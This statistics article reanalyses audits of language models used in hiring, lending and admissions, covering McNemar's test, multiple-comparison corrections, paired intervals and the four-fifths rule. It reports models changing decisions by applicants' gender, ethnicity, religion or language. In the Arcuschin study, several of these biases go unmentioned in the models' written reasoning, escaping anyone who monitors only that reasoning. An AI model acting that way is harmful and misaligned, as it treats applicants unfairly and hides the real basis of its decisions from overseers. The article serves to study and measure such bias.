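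Counting the comparisons that a researcher could have made is harder than counting those in a table. Gelman has since called it ironic that he now spends "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons", according to *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog. He worries about choices that depend on the data, which can produce false findings even when a researcher runs only one test. Sorokovikova and colleagues made such a choice when they built their two combined personas from the highest and lowest salaries they had just seen. But they collected new replies for the comparison, which removes most of the problem. If they had reused the old ones, neither a correction for 40 tests nor a multilevel model of those 40 would have accounted for the selection.

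## Searching seven language models for unstated biases

In the studies above, researchers chose in advance which attributes to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the attributes instead. They then tested whether each one affected seven other models' decisions about job applicants, borrowers and prospective students. They flagged 52 biases in these models, all of which were released in 2025. The paper doesn't report sign counts, but it gives enough figures to calculate some of them.

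### How the pipeline proposes and filters attributes

The pipeline starts with 1,336 résumés paired with job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications or 1,500 synthetic student applications. It sorts them into ten groups of similar texts and gives three from each group to OpenAI's o3, which lists attributes that a biased person might act on. o3 is not given the decisions of the models under test.

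Another model then writes two versions of each application for each attribute. One student application, for example, is about Christopher Taylor ("he") in one version and Christina Taylor ("she") in the other, with the same grades. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected him because of a low SAT score and admitted her with the same score, praising her entrepreneurial spirit. A third model checks samples of these pairs, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded attributes whose two versions also differed in other ways that could affect the decision. Résumé length failed this check because the longer résumés also listed more achievements.

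The models write out their reasoning before they decide. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for biases that this reasoning doesn't mention, because a person who monitors only the reasoning would miss them. They dropped any attribute that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. This removed some of the largest effects, including one where moving a job applicant's address to the employer's city raised a model's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, because the model discussed location in its reasoning.

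Of the 52 remaining biases, 23 are in hiring, 18 in loans and 11 in admissions. All the gender biases favour women, and all the racial or ethnic ones favour minority groups. The total overstates the variety because the pipeline often tests one attribute in several ways. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 has four gender biases in hiring, which differ in how the rewriting signals gender. Grouping all 52 by model, task and broad attribute (such as gender, or race and ethnicity) leaves 31 groups.

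### McNemar's test

Each application produces two yes-or-no decisions, so the sample difference can only be +1, 0 or −1. McNemar's test, from 1947, is a sign test on the discordant pairs. Let b be the number of applications that the model accepts only in one version, and c the number that it accepts only in the other. If the attribute has no overall effect and b + c is large,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

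is approximately a standard normal value, and gives the p-value.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, work through a study in which doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed oversensitive airways, one recovered and 13 stayed the same. McNemar's formula gives z = 6/√8 = 2.12 and a p-value of 0.034. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities and gives 0.070. The mid-p version, a compromise, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.039.

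Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version. Across their 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0% at a nominal 5%, while the mid-p version's averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The choice matters most when there are few discordant pairs, as in the persona experiment of Sorokovikova and colleagues. Five discordant questions that all go the same way have an exact p-value of 0.0625 and a mid-p value of 0.031.

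Tests of language models often produce few discordant pairs. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, the median comparison had 18, and 20 of the 114 comparisons had fewer than ten. The researchers used the exact test there because the usual alternative, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample many times, which can make a handful of changes in the same direction look like a stable average.

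*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that unchanged decisions don't affect the p-value. If 91 decisions change in one direction and 35 in the other, the p-value is the same for 1,490 applications as for 149,000, although 8.5% of decisions change in the first case and 0.085% in the second.

### Why the divisor counts abandoned attributes

Arcuschin and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction separately to each combination of model and task, which makes 21 families of tests. The appendix gives the number of attributes as "typically 30–190 per model", but its tables of filtering steps imply between 10 and 99 for each model and task, or 1,194 in all. With 21 families at 5% each, the whole search should produce at most about one false positive on average, if the p-values are valid.

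For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the pipeline began with 152 attributes and removed 68 before testing because Claude already cited them when judging the original applications. It tested the other 84, so the corrected significance level was 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. It then dropped 59 attributes that Claude cited when its decision changed, and stopped testing 20 that seemed unlikely to reach significance. Three of the remaining five were significant.

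Dividing the 0.05 significance level by five instead of 84 would be wrong, because the five remaining attributes were selected partly for their strong results. If none of the 84 attributes had any effect, the pipeline would keep nearly all the potential false positives, because it drops the attributes with the weakest early results. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a level of 0.05/5 = 0.01 would be close to 1 − 0.99^84, or 57%.

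With a divisor of 84, abandoning an attribute doesn't raise the error rate, since it can only remove a significant result. The 68 attributes removed at the start don't need to count toward the divisor, because the pipeline removed them before comparing any decisions on the two versions.

The pipeline drops attributes with low conditional power, which is the probability of a significant result at the end if the effect seen so far continues. Once an attribute has at least 25 discordant pairs, the pipeline simulates the remaining data many times and drops the attribute if fewer than 1% of the simulations reach significance. In hiring, it dropped listing one's pronouns, which had lowered an acceptance rate from 29.1% to 27.5%. That 1.6-point difference is slightly larger than the smallest bias the pipeline flagged.

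### Up to six looks at the data

The pipeline tests each attribute on 200 applications, then on progressively more, and stops early if the evidence is strong. The loan test has up to six stages. The sample sizes in the appendix suggest that the totals are 200, 400, 800, 1,490, 2,191 and 2,500 applications, and that the smaller groups of similar texts are used up before the last stage.

Every look is another chance for a false positive. A researcher who tests a true null hypothesis at 0.05 after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, will reject it about 14% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming method, which statisticians developed for clinical trials, avoids most of this by setting very strict thresholds at the start. If t is the share of the data collected so far, then

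critical value at that look = final critical value / √t

For Claude's 84 loan attributes, the final critical value is 3.43.

| Applications so far | Share of the data | Critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 12.1 |
| 400 | 16% | 8.6 |
| 800 | 32% | 6.1 |
| 1,490 | 60% | 4.4 |
| 2,191 | 88% | 3.7 |
| 2,500 | 100% | 3.4 |

Claude favoured applicants from ethnic minorities. The test of this bias reached z = 7.3 at 1,490 applications, above the critical value of 4.4, so the pipeline stopped there. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that stopping early and dropping attributes unlikely to show a significant bias cut the cost of the search from about $7,500 to $5,000.

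The thresholds don't quite keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, because the last look uses the full corrected level without subtracting the chances of a false positive at earlier looks. For Claude's loan attributes, this raises the limit on the error rate from 5% to about 5.6%, too little to affect any of the conclusions.

### Rebuilding the sign counts

Claude approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than applicants from majority ones. Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate their method with this result, and give p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ over 2,500 inputs. These three numbers determine the sign counts. The difference between b and c is 0.037 × 2,500 = 92.5, and the p-value corresponds to z = 4.91, so McNemar's formula gives

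b + c = (92.5 / 4.91)² ≈ 355

Claude therefore changed about 224 decisions in favour of the minority-religion version and 131 against it, and left 2,145 the same.

However, 2,500 is probably the size of the whole data set, not the number of applications Claude had judged. The results table marks this bias as an early stop, which would not be possible after all 2,500 applications. Its confidence interval is also exactly as wide as the one for Claude's ethnicity bias, which comes from 1,490 applications. With 1,490, the same calculation gives 91 decisions in favour, 35 against and 1,364 unchanged.

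The table uses this smaller number and adds the five other biases for which the appendix gives a p-value and a sample size. All the counts are approximate, because the published shifts are rounded and the paper doesn't specify which version of McNemar's test it uses.

| Favoured version | Model and task | Net shift, points | Decisions in favour | Decisions against | Unchanged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
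| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 120 | 30 | 1,340 | 4.0 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 97 | 32 | 1,361 | 3.0 |
| Female | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 132 | 76 | 1,082 | 1.7 |
| Speaks Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 68 | 21 | 1,086 | 3.2 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 91 | 35 | 1,364 | 2.6 |
| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 148 | 71 | 1,972 | 2.1 |

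The last column is the paired odds ratio, b divided by c. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of models that write data-analysis code, uses the same ratio but adds 0.5 to each count so that it is defined even when c is zero.

Counts of positive, zero and negative samples distinguish biases with similar net shifts. Gemma's shift for formal tone was almost the same as Gemini's for female gender, but Gemma changed 9% of its decisions when the tone changed, and Gemini changed 16% when the gender changed. Gemini's changes were also less consistent, because 37% of them favoured the male version, while 25% of Gemma's went against its net shift.

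Arcuschin and colleagues write that a 3% effect means about 30 influenced decisions per 1,000 applications. That is the minimum, because 3% is a net figure and changes in opposite directions cancel out. For religion, about 85 decisions per 1,000 changed, but the net shift was 37.

Religion may not have caused all of these changes. The models answered with some randomness and judged each version only once, so some decisions would have changed even if the two texts had been identical. If chance explains all 35 decisions that went against minority religions, it probably also explains about 35 of the 91 that went in favour. The number of decisions that religion changed is therefore between about 55 and 126 of the 1,490. Submitting the same application twice would show how often decisions change by chance, much as Yang and colleagues used paraphrases as a baseline.

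### Seventeen intervals that include zero

All 52 biases passed a corrected significance test, but only 35 (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. GPT-4.1's preference for women in loans, for example, has a published interval from −0.9 to 4.2 points. Arcuschin and colleagues take the 67% as a sign that most of the biases "are not merely noise", which suggests that the other 17 might be.

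The 17 intervals shouldn't include zero. A 95% interval excludes zero if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors away from it. Because of the Bonferroni correction, every bias the pipeline flagged was at least 2.9 standard errors from zero, and more than 3.3 in hiring and loans.

The conflict arises because the intervals don't account for the pairing. Arcuschin and colleagues used a method from Agresti and Caffo (2000), *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, designed for "two independent samples". It adds one success and one failure to each sample, then applies the ordinary formula for two separate groups. It uses only the two acceptance rates, so it can't reflect how often the same application got the same decision twice. The 52 intervals average 5.7 points wide, which is what this formula gives for 1,500 applications and an acceptance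 rate of about 20%.

For paired data, Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, gives the standard error in terms of the discordant counts:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For Claude's ethnicity bias, the paired standard error is √(150 − 5)/1,490, or 0.81 points. This gives a 95% interval of 6.0 ± 1.6 points, about half as wide as the published 6.0 ± 3.3.

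| Bias | Published interval, points | Paired interval, points |
|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity, Claude, loans | 2.7 to 9.3 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| Minority religion, Claude, loans | 0.4 to 7.0 | 2.2 to 5.2 |
| Female, GPT-4.1, loans | −0.9 to 4.2 | 0.7 to 2.7 at the widest |

The paper gives no p-value for GPT-4.1's 1.7-point bias, but its z-score must have passed the final critical value of 3.43, so the standard error is at most 1.7/3.43, or 0.5 points. The interval for religion doesn't depend on whether Claude judged 1,490 or 2,500 applications, because the standard error is close to the net shift divided by z in either case.

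Newcombe tested this simple formula on samples of 10 to 100 pairs and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time on average. Better paired methods exist for small samples. Agresti and Min's method adds half a pair to each of the four possible outcomes, as the CBU statistics Wiki's *R code for running Agresti-Min CI for difference in paired proportions* describes. Tango's method uses the same formula as a paired test, so the test and the interval always agree, according to the medical statistics paper *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*. With more than 1,000 applications and about 100 discordant pairs, these methods give almost the same interval as the simple formula.

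Even a paired 95% interval doesn't account for the number of attributes tested. A Bonferroni correction for Claude's 84 loan attributes widens the ethnicity interval to between 3.2 and 8.8 points, which is still well above zero.

### What the search could detect

The 52 flagged effects range from 1.5 to 6.0 points, with a mean of 3.4 and a median of 3.1. How many smaller biases the search missed depends on its minimal detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a test has a good chance (conventionally 80%) of finding significant. For McNemar's test, it is roughly

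(critical value + 0.84) × √(discordant share / n)

The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Arcuschin and colleagues put the minimal detectable effect at 4 to 5 points for 1,000 to 2,000 applications, which is larger than most of the effects they found. They assumed that 20% of pairs are discordant, the top of the 5% to 20% range they observed. In the six results rebuilt above, 8% to 16% of pairs are discordant. The table gives the minimal detectable effect in points if the pipeline uses every available application and typical numbers of attributes.

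| Task | Applications | Attributes tested | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 75 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 80 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 16 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The search would usually miss a bias of two points in hiring and admissions. Arcuschin and colleagues checked the pipeline by giving a model secret instructions to favour or reject applicants with certain attributes, and the pipeline caught 34 of 40 such cases. But the instructions told the model to "always" approve or reject, so this check doesn't show how well the pipeline finds shifts of a few points.

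Testing more attributes makes small effects even harder to detect. In a follow-up, Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 attributes on Gemma 2 9B, including the demographic groups from an earlier bias benchmark called SALT. Correcting for that many tests lowered the significance level to 0.00018. The model approved women 2.2 points more often (p = 0.003) and African Americans 1.8 points more often (p = 0.002). Neither result was significant, and they describe the outcome as a strong negative result. But both shifts are about as large as some that they count as biases in the main study, and both would be significant in a family of 16 attributes, so the evidence against bias in this model is weak. They count only one attribute as significant, a lower loan-to-income ratio, but its printed p-value of 0.001 is also above the corrected level.

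### Why flagged effects tend to be too large

An estimate is the true effect plus random error. A study that reports only significant results keeps the estimates that error made too large and discards many that error made too small, so the reported effects are too large on average. This is the same problem as Gelman and colleagues' Type M error, mentioned above.

The size of the exaggeration can be calculated from the normal distribution. For loans, with 2,500 applications, 80 attributes and 10% discordant pairs, the standard error is 0.63 points, so an estimate must be at least 2.2 points to be significant.

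| True effect, points | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3% | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 40% | 2.6 |
| 3.0 | 91% | 3.1 |
| 4.0 | over 99% | 4.0 |

A true effect of one point is rarely flagged, but when it is, the estimate is more than twice the true size. Estimates of effects of three points or more are almost never exaggerated by much. The estimate of Claude's ethnicity bias, 6.0 points (z = 7.3), is probably close to the true size.

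Stopping tests early also inflates the estimated effects. With 10% discordant pairs, an estimated effect must reach about 3.6 points to be significant at 1,490 applications, so testing of an attribute whose true effect is 2.5 points can stop there only if the estimate is much too large. At least 35 of the 52 biases show signs that testing stopped early.

The correction and the early thresholds suppress borderline detections, which raises the average of the effect sizes that remain. Arcuschin and colleagues instead write that their effect sizes "should be read as lower bounds" because of this suppression. Their reasoning holds for the number of biases, since the search surely missed some, but not for the sizes.

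The paper's follow-up tests include an example. One measured the effect of fluency in four languages on four models, with only 200 résumés each. Spanish fluency raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by 5.0 points (uncorrected p = 0.031), one of the largest of the 16 effects. Another ran Gemma 3 12B on all 1,336 or so résumés, in three versions rewritten from scratch. Spanish fluency raised the rate by 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points, an average of 1.6. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemma's answers were random only in the 200-résumé test, but selecting the largest effects would produce a drop of this size.

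The larger test covered nine attributes, four of which had counted as significant biases in earlier runs. Those four had an average effect of 1.6 points, slightly smaller than the 2.0 points for the other five. This may be partly because most of the earlier evidence for the four came from other models.

McNemar's test also leaves out variation between the three rewrites. For one version of the gender attribute, the effects were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points, although the résumés, model and attribute were the same. The p-value treats the rewriting as fixed, much as the tests on film reviews treated each trained classifier as fixed.

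Arcuschin and colleagues also ran the whole search five times on loans with Gemma 3 12B. It found a gender bias in all five runs, biases for flawless English and formal tone in four, and a bias for minority ethnicity in only two. They stress that no run contradicted another. Like the ethnicity bias, an attribute with a true effect of about two points would be significant in roughly two runs out of five. According to the table above, the estimates in those significant runs would be about 30% too high on average.

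## Résumé screening: counting significant tests and counting people

Arcuschin and colleagues reported each bias as a shift in acceptance rates, so readers can estimate how many applicants it affects. Other studies report the share of tests that were significant in each direction, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did when they sorted 219 systems into three groups. In résumé screening, people have mistaken a share of tests for a share of applicants.

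### Twenty-seven tests for race and 27 for gender

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three text-embedding models, which are often used to search documents. They treated each job description as a search query and ranked résumés by their cosine similarity to it. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, including chief executive and secondary school teacher.

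Wilson and Caliskan made 80 copies of each résumé that differed only in the first name, using 20 names typical of each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. For every job description, they selected the top 10% of the copies from the same occupation. They then ran a chi-square test, which compares the number selected from each group with the number expected if the groups did equally well. With three models and nine occupations, they ran 27 tests for each pair of groups. They used a significance level of 0.05 and reported no correction for multiple tests.

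| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first group | Not significant | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Male and female names | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White women and White men | 7 | 15 | 5 |

The paper reports that the models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6% and neither in 6.3%, but the last two figures do not correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27. According to the text, only one model ever favoured Black names, and only in two occupations, so the counts are two tests for Black names and two for neither.

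Of the 27 race tests, 25 were significant. If none of the models had been biased, about 1.4 would have been expected to be significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 27 tests would lower the significance level to 0.0019. The paper doesn't report p-values, so the number of tests that would pass is unknown, but chance can't explain most of the 25.

The choice of names mattered much more. The White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, a ratio chosen to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to White names that were about as common as the Black ones, 14 tests favoured Black names and six favoured White names. No correction for multiple tests could have revealed this reversal, because each p-value is calculated for a fixed list of names.

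### From 85% of tests to "85% of the time"

*AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), a news page from the University of Washington, reports that the models "favored white-associated names 85% of the time". The 85% is the share of tests that detected a White advantage of any size, but many readers would take it to mean that a White applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant in 85 of 100 contests.

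Wilson and Caliskan make the same mistake in their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). They write that, compared with White men's names, Black men's names were selected "0% of the time". If that were true of applicants, no résumé with a Black man's name would have reached the top 10%. They also write that the models selected both groups "at equal rates" in the tests without a significant difference, but a large p-value doesn't show that the rates were equal.

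The study shows the differences in selection rates only in charts, without printed values. However, the smallest difference that could have been significant can be calculated. If two groups are the same size and the model selects 10% of all copies, the gap between their selection rates must be at least

0.2 × 1.96 / √n

where n is the number of selected copies. The paper doesn't make clear whether each test pools all the job descriptions in an occupation. The table covers both possibilities, using the numbers of résumés and job descriptions in the paper.

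| What the test covers | Selected copies | Smallest significant gap, points | White share of the selected copies at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teaching job | 160 | 3.1 | 57.7% |
| All 52 teaching jobs | 8,320 | 0.43 | 51.1% |
| All 99 accounting jobs | 105,336 | 0.12 | 50.3% |

If Wilson and Caliskan pooled the jobs, a test could count as favouring White names when 50.3% of the selected copies had a White name. The chi-square test also assumes that selections are independent, but a strong résumé may have all 80 of its copies selected, which adds 40 to each side, and the same 80 names recur for every résumé and job. A résumé's copies tend to be selected or rejected together, which probably makes the counts steadier than the test assumes. Because the names repeat, the test understates the uncertainty about how other names would fare.

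### Eighty-five per cent of tests and one point of difference

Suppose 27 companies each screen 16,000 applicants from group A and 16,000 from group B. Every company's model selects 10.5% of group A and 9.5% of group B on average. The standard error of the difference is 0.34 percentage points, so a typical test gives z = 2.98, and about 85% of the tests are significant in favour of group A. Someone could report that the models favoured group A 85% of the time. Yet each company passes about 1,680 people from group A and 1,520 from group B, so group A makes up 52.5% of those selected.

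If the selection rates stay the same and only the number of applicants changes, the share of significant tests can be almost anything.

| Applicants per group | Extra people selected from group A | Expected tests favouring A, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 9 |
| 16,000 | 160 | 23 |
| 64,000 | 640 | 27 |

A severe bias can also produce few significant tests. If a model selects 10% of one group and 5% of the other, applicants in the second group are half as likely to be selected. With 100 applicants per group, only about a quarter of the tests would be significant.

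### A lower bound on the number of real effects

A count of significant tests can also include false positives. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) address this problem for comparisons of two algorithms on many data sets. They replace the number of data sets where p ≤ 0.05 with a lower bound that has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true number of data sets with an effect.

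To calculate the bound, a researcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest. The claim that at least u data sets have an effect needs

(N − u + 1) × p₍u₎ ≤ α

where p₍u₎ is the p-value in position u. The bound is the largest u for which this and every earlier claim hold. It equals the number of hypotheses that Holm's correction rejects, so it needs no assumption about how the data sets depend on each other. A version based on a method by Ronald Fisher multiplies the larger p-values together instead. It often gives a higher bound but requires independent data sets.

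Their example with the most data sets compares two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages. Eleven languages have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The sixth smallest p-value is 0.0008, and 18 × 0.0008 = 0.014, which is below 0.05. The seventh is 0.0081, and 17 × 0.0081 = 0.138, which is above 0.05, so the bound is six. Fisher's version gives 16, which is more than the plain count. This is because seven of the languages that miss significance have p-values between 0.06 and 0.12, and that many moderately small values would be unlikely if the programs performed equally well. Fisher's version can't identify the 16 languages.

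Dror and colleagues define an effect as the first program outperforming the second, but they appear to have used two-sided p-values in this example. According to their accuracy figures, the first program was better in only four of the 11 significant languages and in three of the six that pass Holm's correction. The bound of six therefore applies to languages where the programs differ in either direction. A study of bias would need one-sided p-values and a separate bound for each group.

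In a simulation with 100 independent data sets and no real effects, the plain count was too high in 96.3% of runs, the Bonferroni-based bound in 0.1% and Fisher's version in 2.1%. In theory, the plain count should be too high in 99.4% of runs and the Bonferroni-based bound in 4.9%. When some of the data sets were correlated, Fisher's version was too high in 23.4% of runs and the Bonferroni-based bound in 4.6%.

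Calculating the bound would require Wilson and Caliskan's p-values, but the number of significant tests gives a rough answer. If only 21 of the 27 race tests had a real White advantage, the other six would have to include at least two false positives in that direction. The chance of this is under 1% if the tests are independent and valid, so at least 22 of the advantages would be real. This estimate is optimistic because the tests share names and résumés. It also counts any real advantage, even one as small as the one-point difference at each of the invented companies above.

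### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

US employment law has a rough standard for when a difference in selection rates is large enough to matter. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This four-fifths rule is part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

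The invented companies have an impact ratio of 9.5/10.5, or 0.90, so they pass even though 85% of their tests are significant. The model that selects 10% and 5% has a ratio of 0.5 and fails whether or not the difference is significant. Under the regulation, smaller differences may still count if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms".

The ratio is very noisy in small samples. If an unbiased tool selects 10% of applicants and an auditor has data on 100 applicants from each group, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance in about 59% of audits. An auditor therefore needs a significance test to guard against chance results, but also needs the ratio because a significant difference can be too small to matter.

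Raghavan and Kim (2026) argue that the four-fifths rule and the more robust statistical tests share critical limitations. Courts use these tests to decide whether a past practice deserves further scrutiny, while developers who adopt them as fairness metrics use them in advance, as targets for shaping a model. A developer who adjusts a model until its ratio reaches 0.81 on the test data cannot be sure that the ratio will hold for other applicants or at a different cutoff.

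### Impact ratios in New York City's audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit. A 2023 final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out how to calculate the impact ratios that auditors report for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

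For a tool that gives scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a gap among the top candidates. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. At the median, which the audit uses, the groups' rates are 54% and 46%, a ratio of 0.85, which is above four-fifths. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the rates are 11.7% and 8.3%, and the ratio falls to 0.70, below four-fifths.

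Wilson and Caliskan point out in their Brookings summary that the law exempts companies that use AI alongside human decision-makers, and that companies decide for themselves whether they qualify.

### Changes in federal policy

The four-fifths rule has lost much of its federal support since 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, explained in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how employers might assess adverse impact from AI tools. The agency removed its AI guidance in January 2025.

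On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules.

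The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360 reported in October 2026 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, noted that the White House had extended the guidelines' record-keeping requirement to June 2029.

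*Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an article in the Daily Report, a legal newspaper, advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact (unintended but disproportionate harm to a group), because liability for it will not disappear with the guidelines. Local Law 144 doesn't depend on the four-fifths threshold either. The ratio is still useful for measuring the size of a disparity, but the 0.8 threshold was always a convention, and its legal authority is now weak.

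### Fourteen chat models with sign counts

An audit can count both significant tests and people. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 chat models to decide, "yes" or "no", whether to call an applicant for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a typically Black or typically White name, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 male-female pairs. They report the gap in percentage points, a 95% interval and the number of discordant pairs in each direction.

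On race, one model significantly favoured White names, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference. A Bonferroni correction for 14 tests reduces the number favouring Black names from nine to seven. In the style of the university's news page, the result would be that the models favoured Black names 64% of the time, or 50% after correction. The largest gap was 3.0 points.

The table shows four of the 27 comparisons. The impact ratios assume that the printed callback rate is the average of the two groups.

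| Model and comparison | Only White or male applicant called | Same decision | Only Black or female applicant called | Gap, points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, race | 953 | 22,628 | 443 | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, race | 1,460 | 20,381 | 2,183 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-120b, race | 1,382 | 21,221 | 1,421 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 1,137 | 42,985 | 3,926 | 5.8 | 0.79 |

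Twenty-one of the 27 comparisons were significant before correction, but only Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women falls below the four-fifths threshold. GPT-oss-120b had no significant race gap, yet it changed its decision in 11.7% of pairs. Gemma 4 31B significantly favoured Black names but changed its decision in only 2.3% of pairs. Gao and colleagues had turned off random sampling, so GPT-oss-120b was probably reacting to particular names, with effects that cancel out across the two groups.

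The impact ratio depends heavily on the callback rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo called about 91% of applicants, so a two-point gap hardly lowers the ratio. It rejected about 10.1% of Black applicants and 7.9% of White ones, so Black applicants were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. In a well-known 2004 field experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, human employers called back 6.5% of Black applicants and 9.7% of White ones. That 3.2-point gap is about the same as Llama's, but the experiment's impact ratio is about 0.67.

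The callback rates need checking because GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the profiles came from similar material. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their intervals account for the four pairs that share each job posting, but not for the reuse of names across postings. Their conclusion that models have reversed direction since 2023 rests on a single 2023 model.

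All the racial biases that Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search found in hiring also favoured minority applicants. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested mostly favoured White names, but they ranked résumés instead of answering yes or no, and the result reversed when the names were equally common. Gao and colleagues didn't match their names by frequency, so name frequency may have influenced the gaps they found too.

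## Ranking many models on the same questions

The résumé audits tested one model at a time on two versions of an application. A leaderboard ranks many models on the same questions, and every claim that one model is better than another is a comparison. With K models, the number of pairs is

K(K − 1)/2

so four models give 6 comparisons, nine give 36 and twenty give 190.

Most papers that introduce a benchmark test none of these pairs. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published up to 2024, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately on the review's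 questions as a whole.

### Fifteen pairs from six models

Mandujano Reyes (2026) worked through an example with six small open models, all long superseded, in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. Each model answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%.

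In paired tests of all 15 pairs of six models, five differences were significant at the 0.05 level, and three of them remained significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. If the models were equally good, fewer than one of the 15 tests would be significant on average.

Without pairing, five differences are also significant before correction, but pairing matters a great deal after correction. The standard error of the gap between the best and worst models is about 1.6 points without pairing and 1.28 points with it. Judging by the printed standard errors, that 5.3-point gap is the only one that would survive a Bonferroni correction without pairing.

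The lead of Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Yi-6B, one of the three surviving results, is borderline. When Mandujano Reyes replaced the paired tests with a mixed model, the p-value for this lead was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test of whether all the models are equally accurate. A repeated-measures ANOVA compares the variation between models with the variation that remains after accounting for each question's difficulty. Its p-value here was 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for an ordinary ANOVA, which ignores which question each answer belongs to. A significant result doesn't show which models differ, so pairwise tests are still needed, and these must be corrected for multiple comparisons.

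### Why the tests overlap

If the six pairwise tests among four equally good models were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^6, or 26.5%. Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 evaluations in which four such models answered the same 400 questions. At least one of the six uncorrected tests was significant in 19.2% of the evaluations. The rate was 4.2% with a Bonferroni correction and 5.2% with the single ANOVA.

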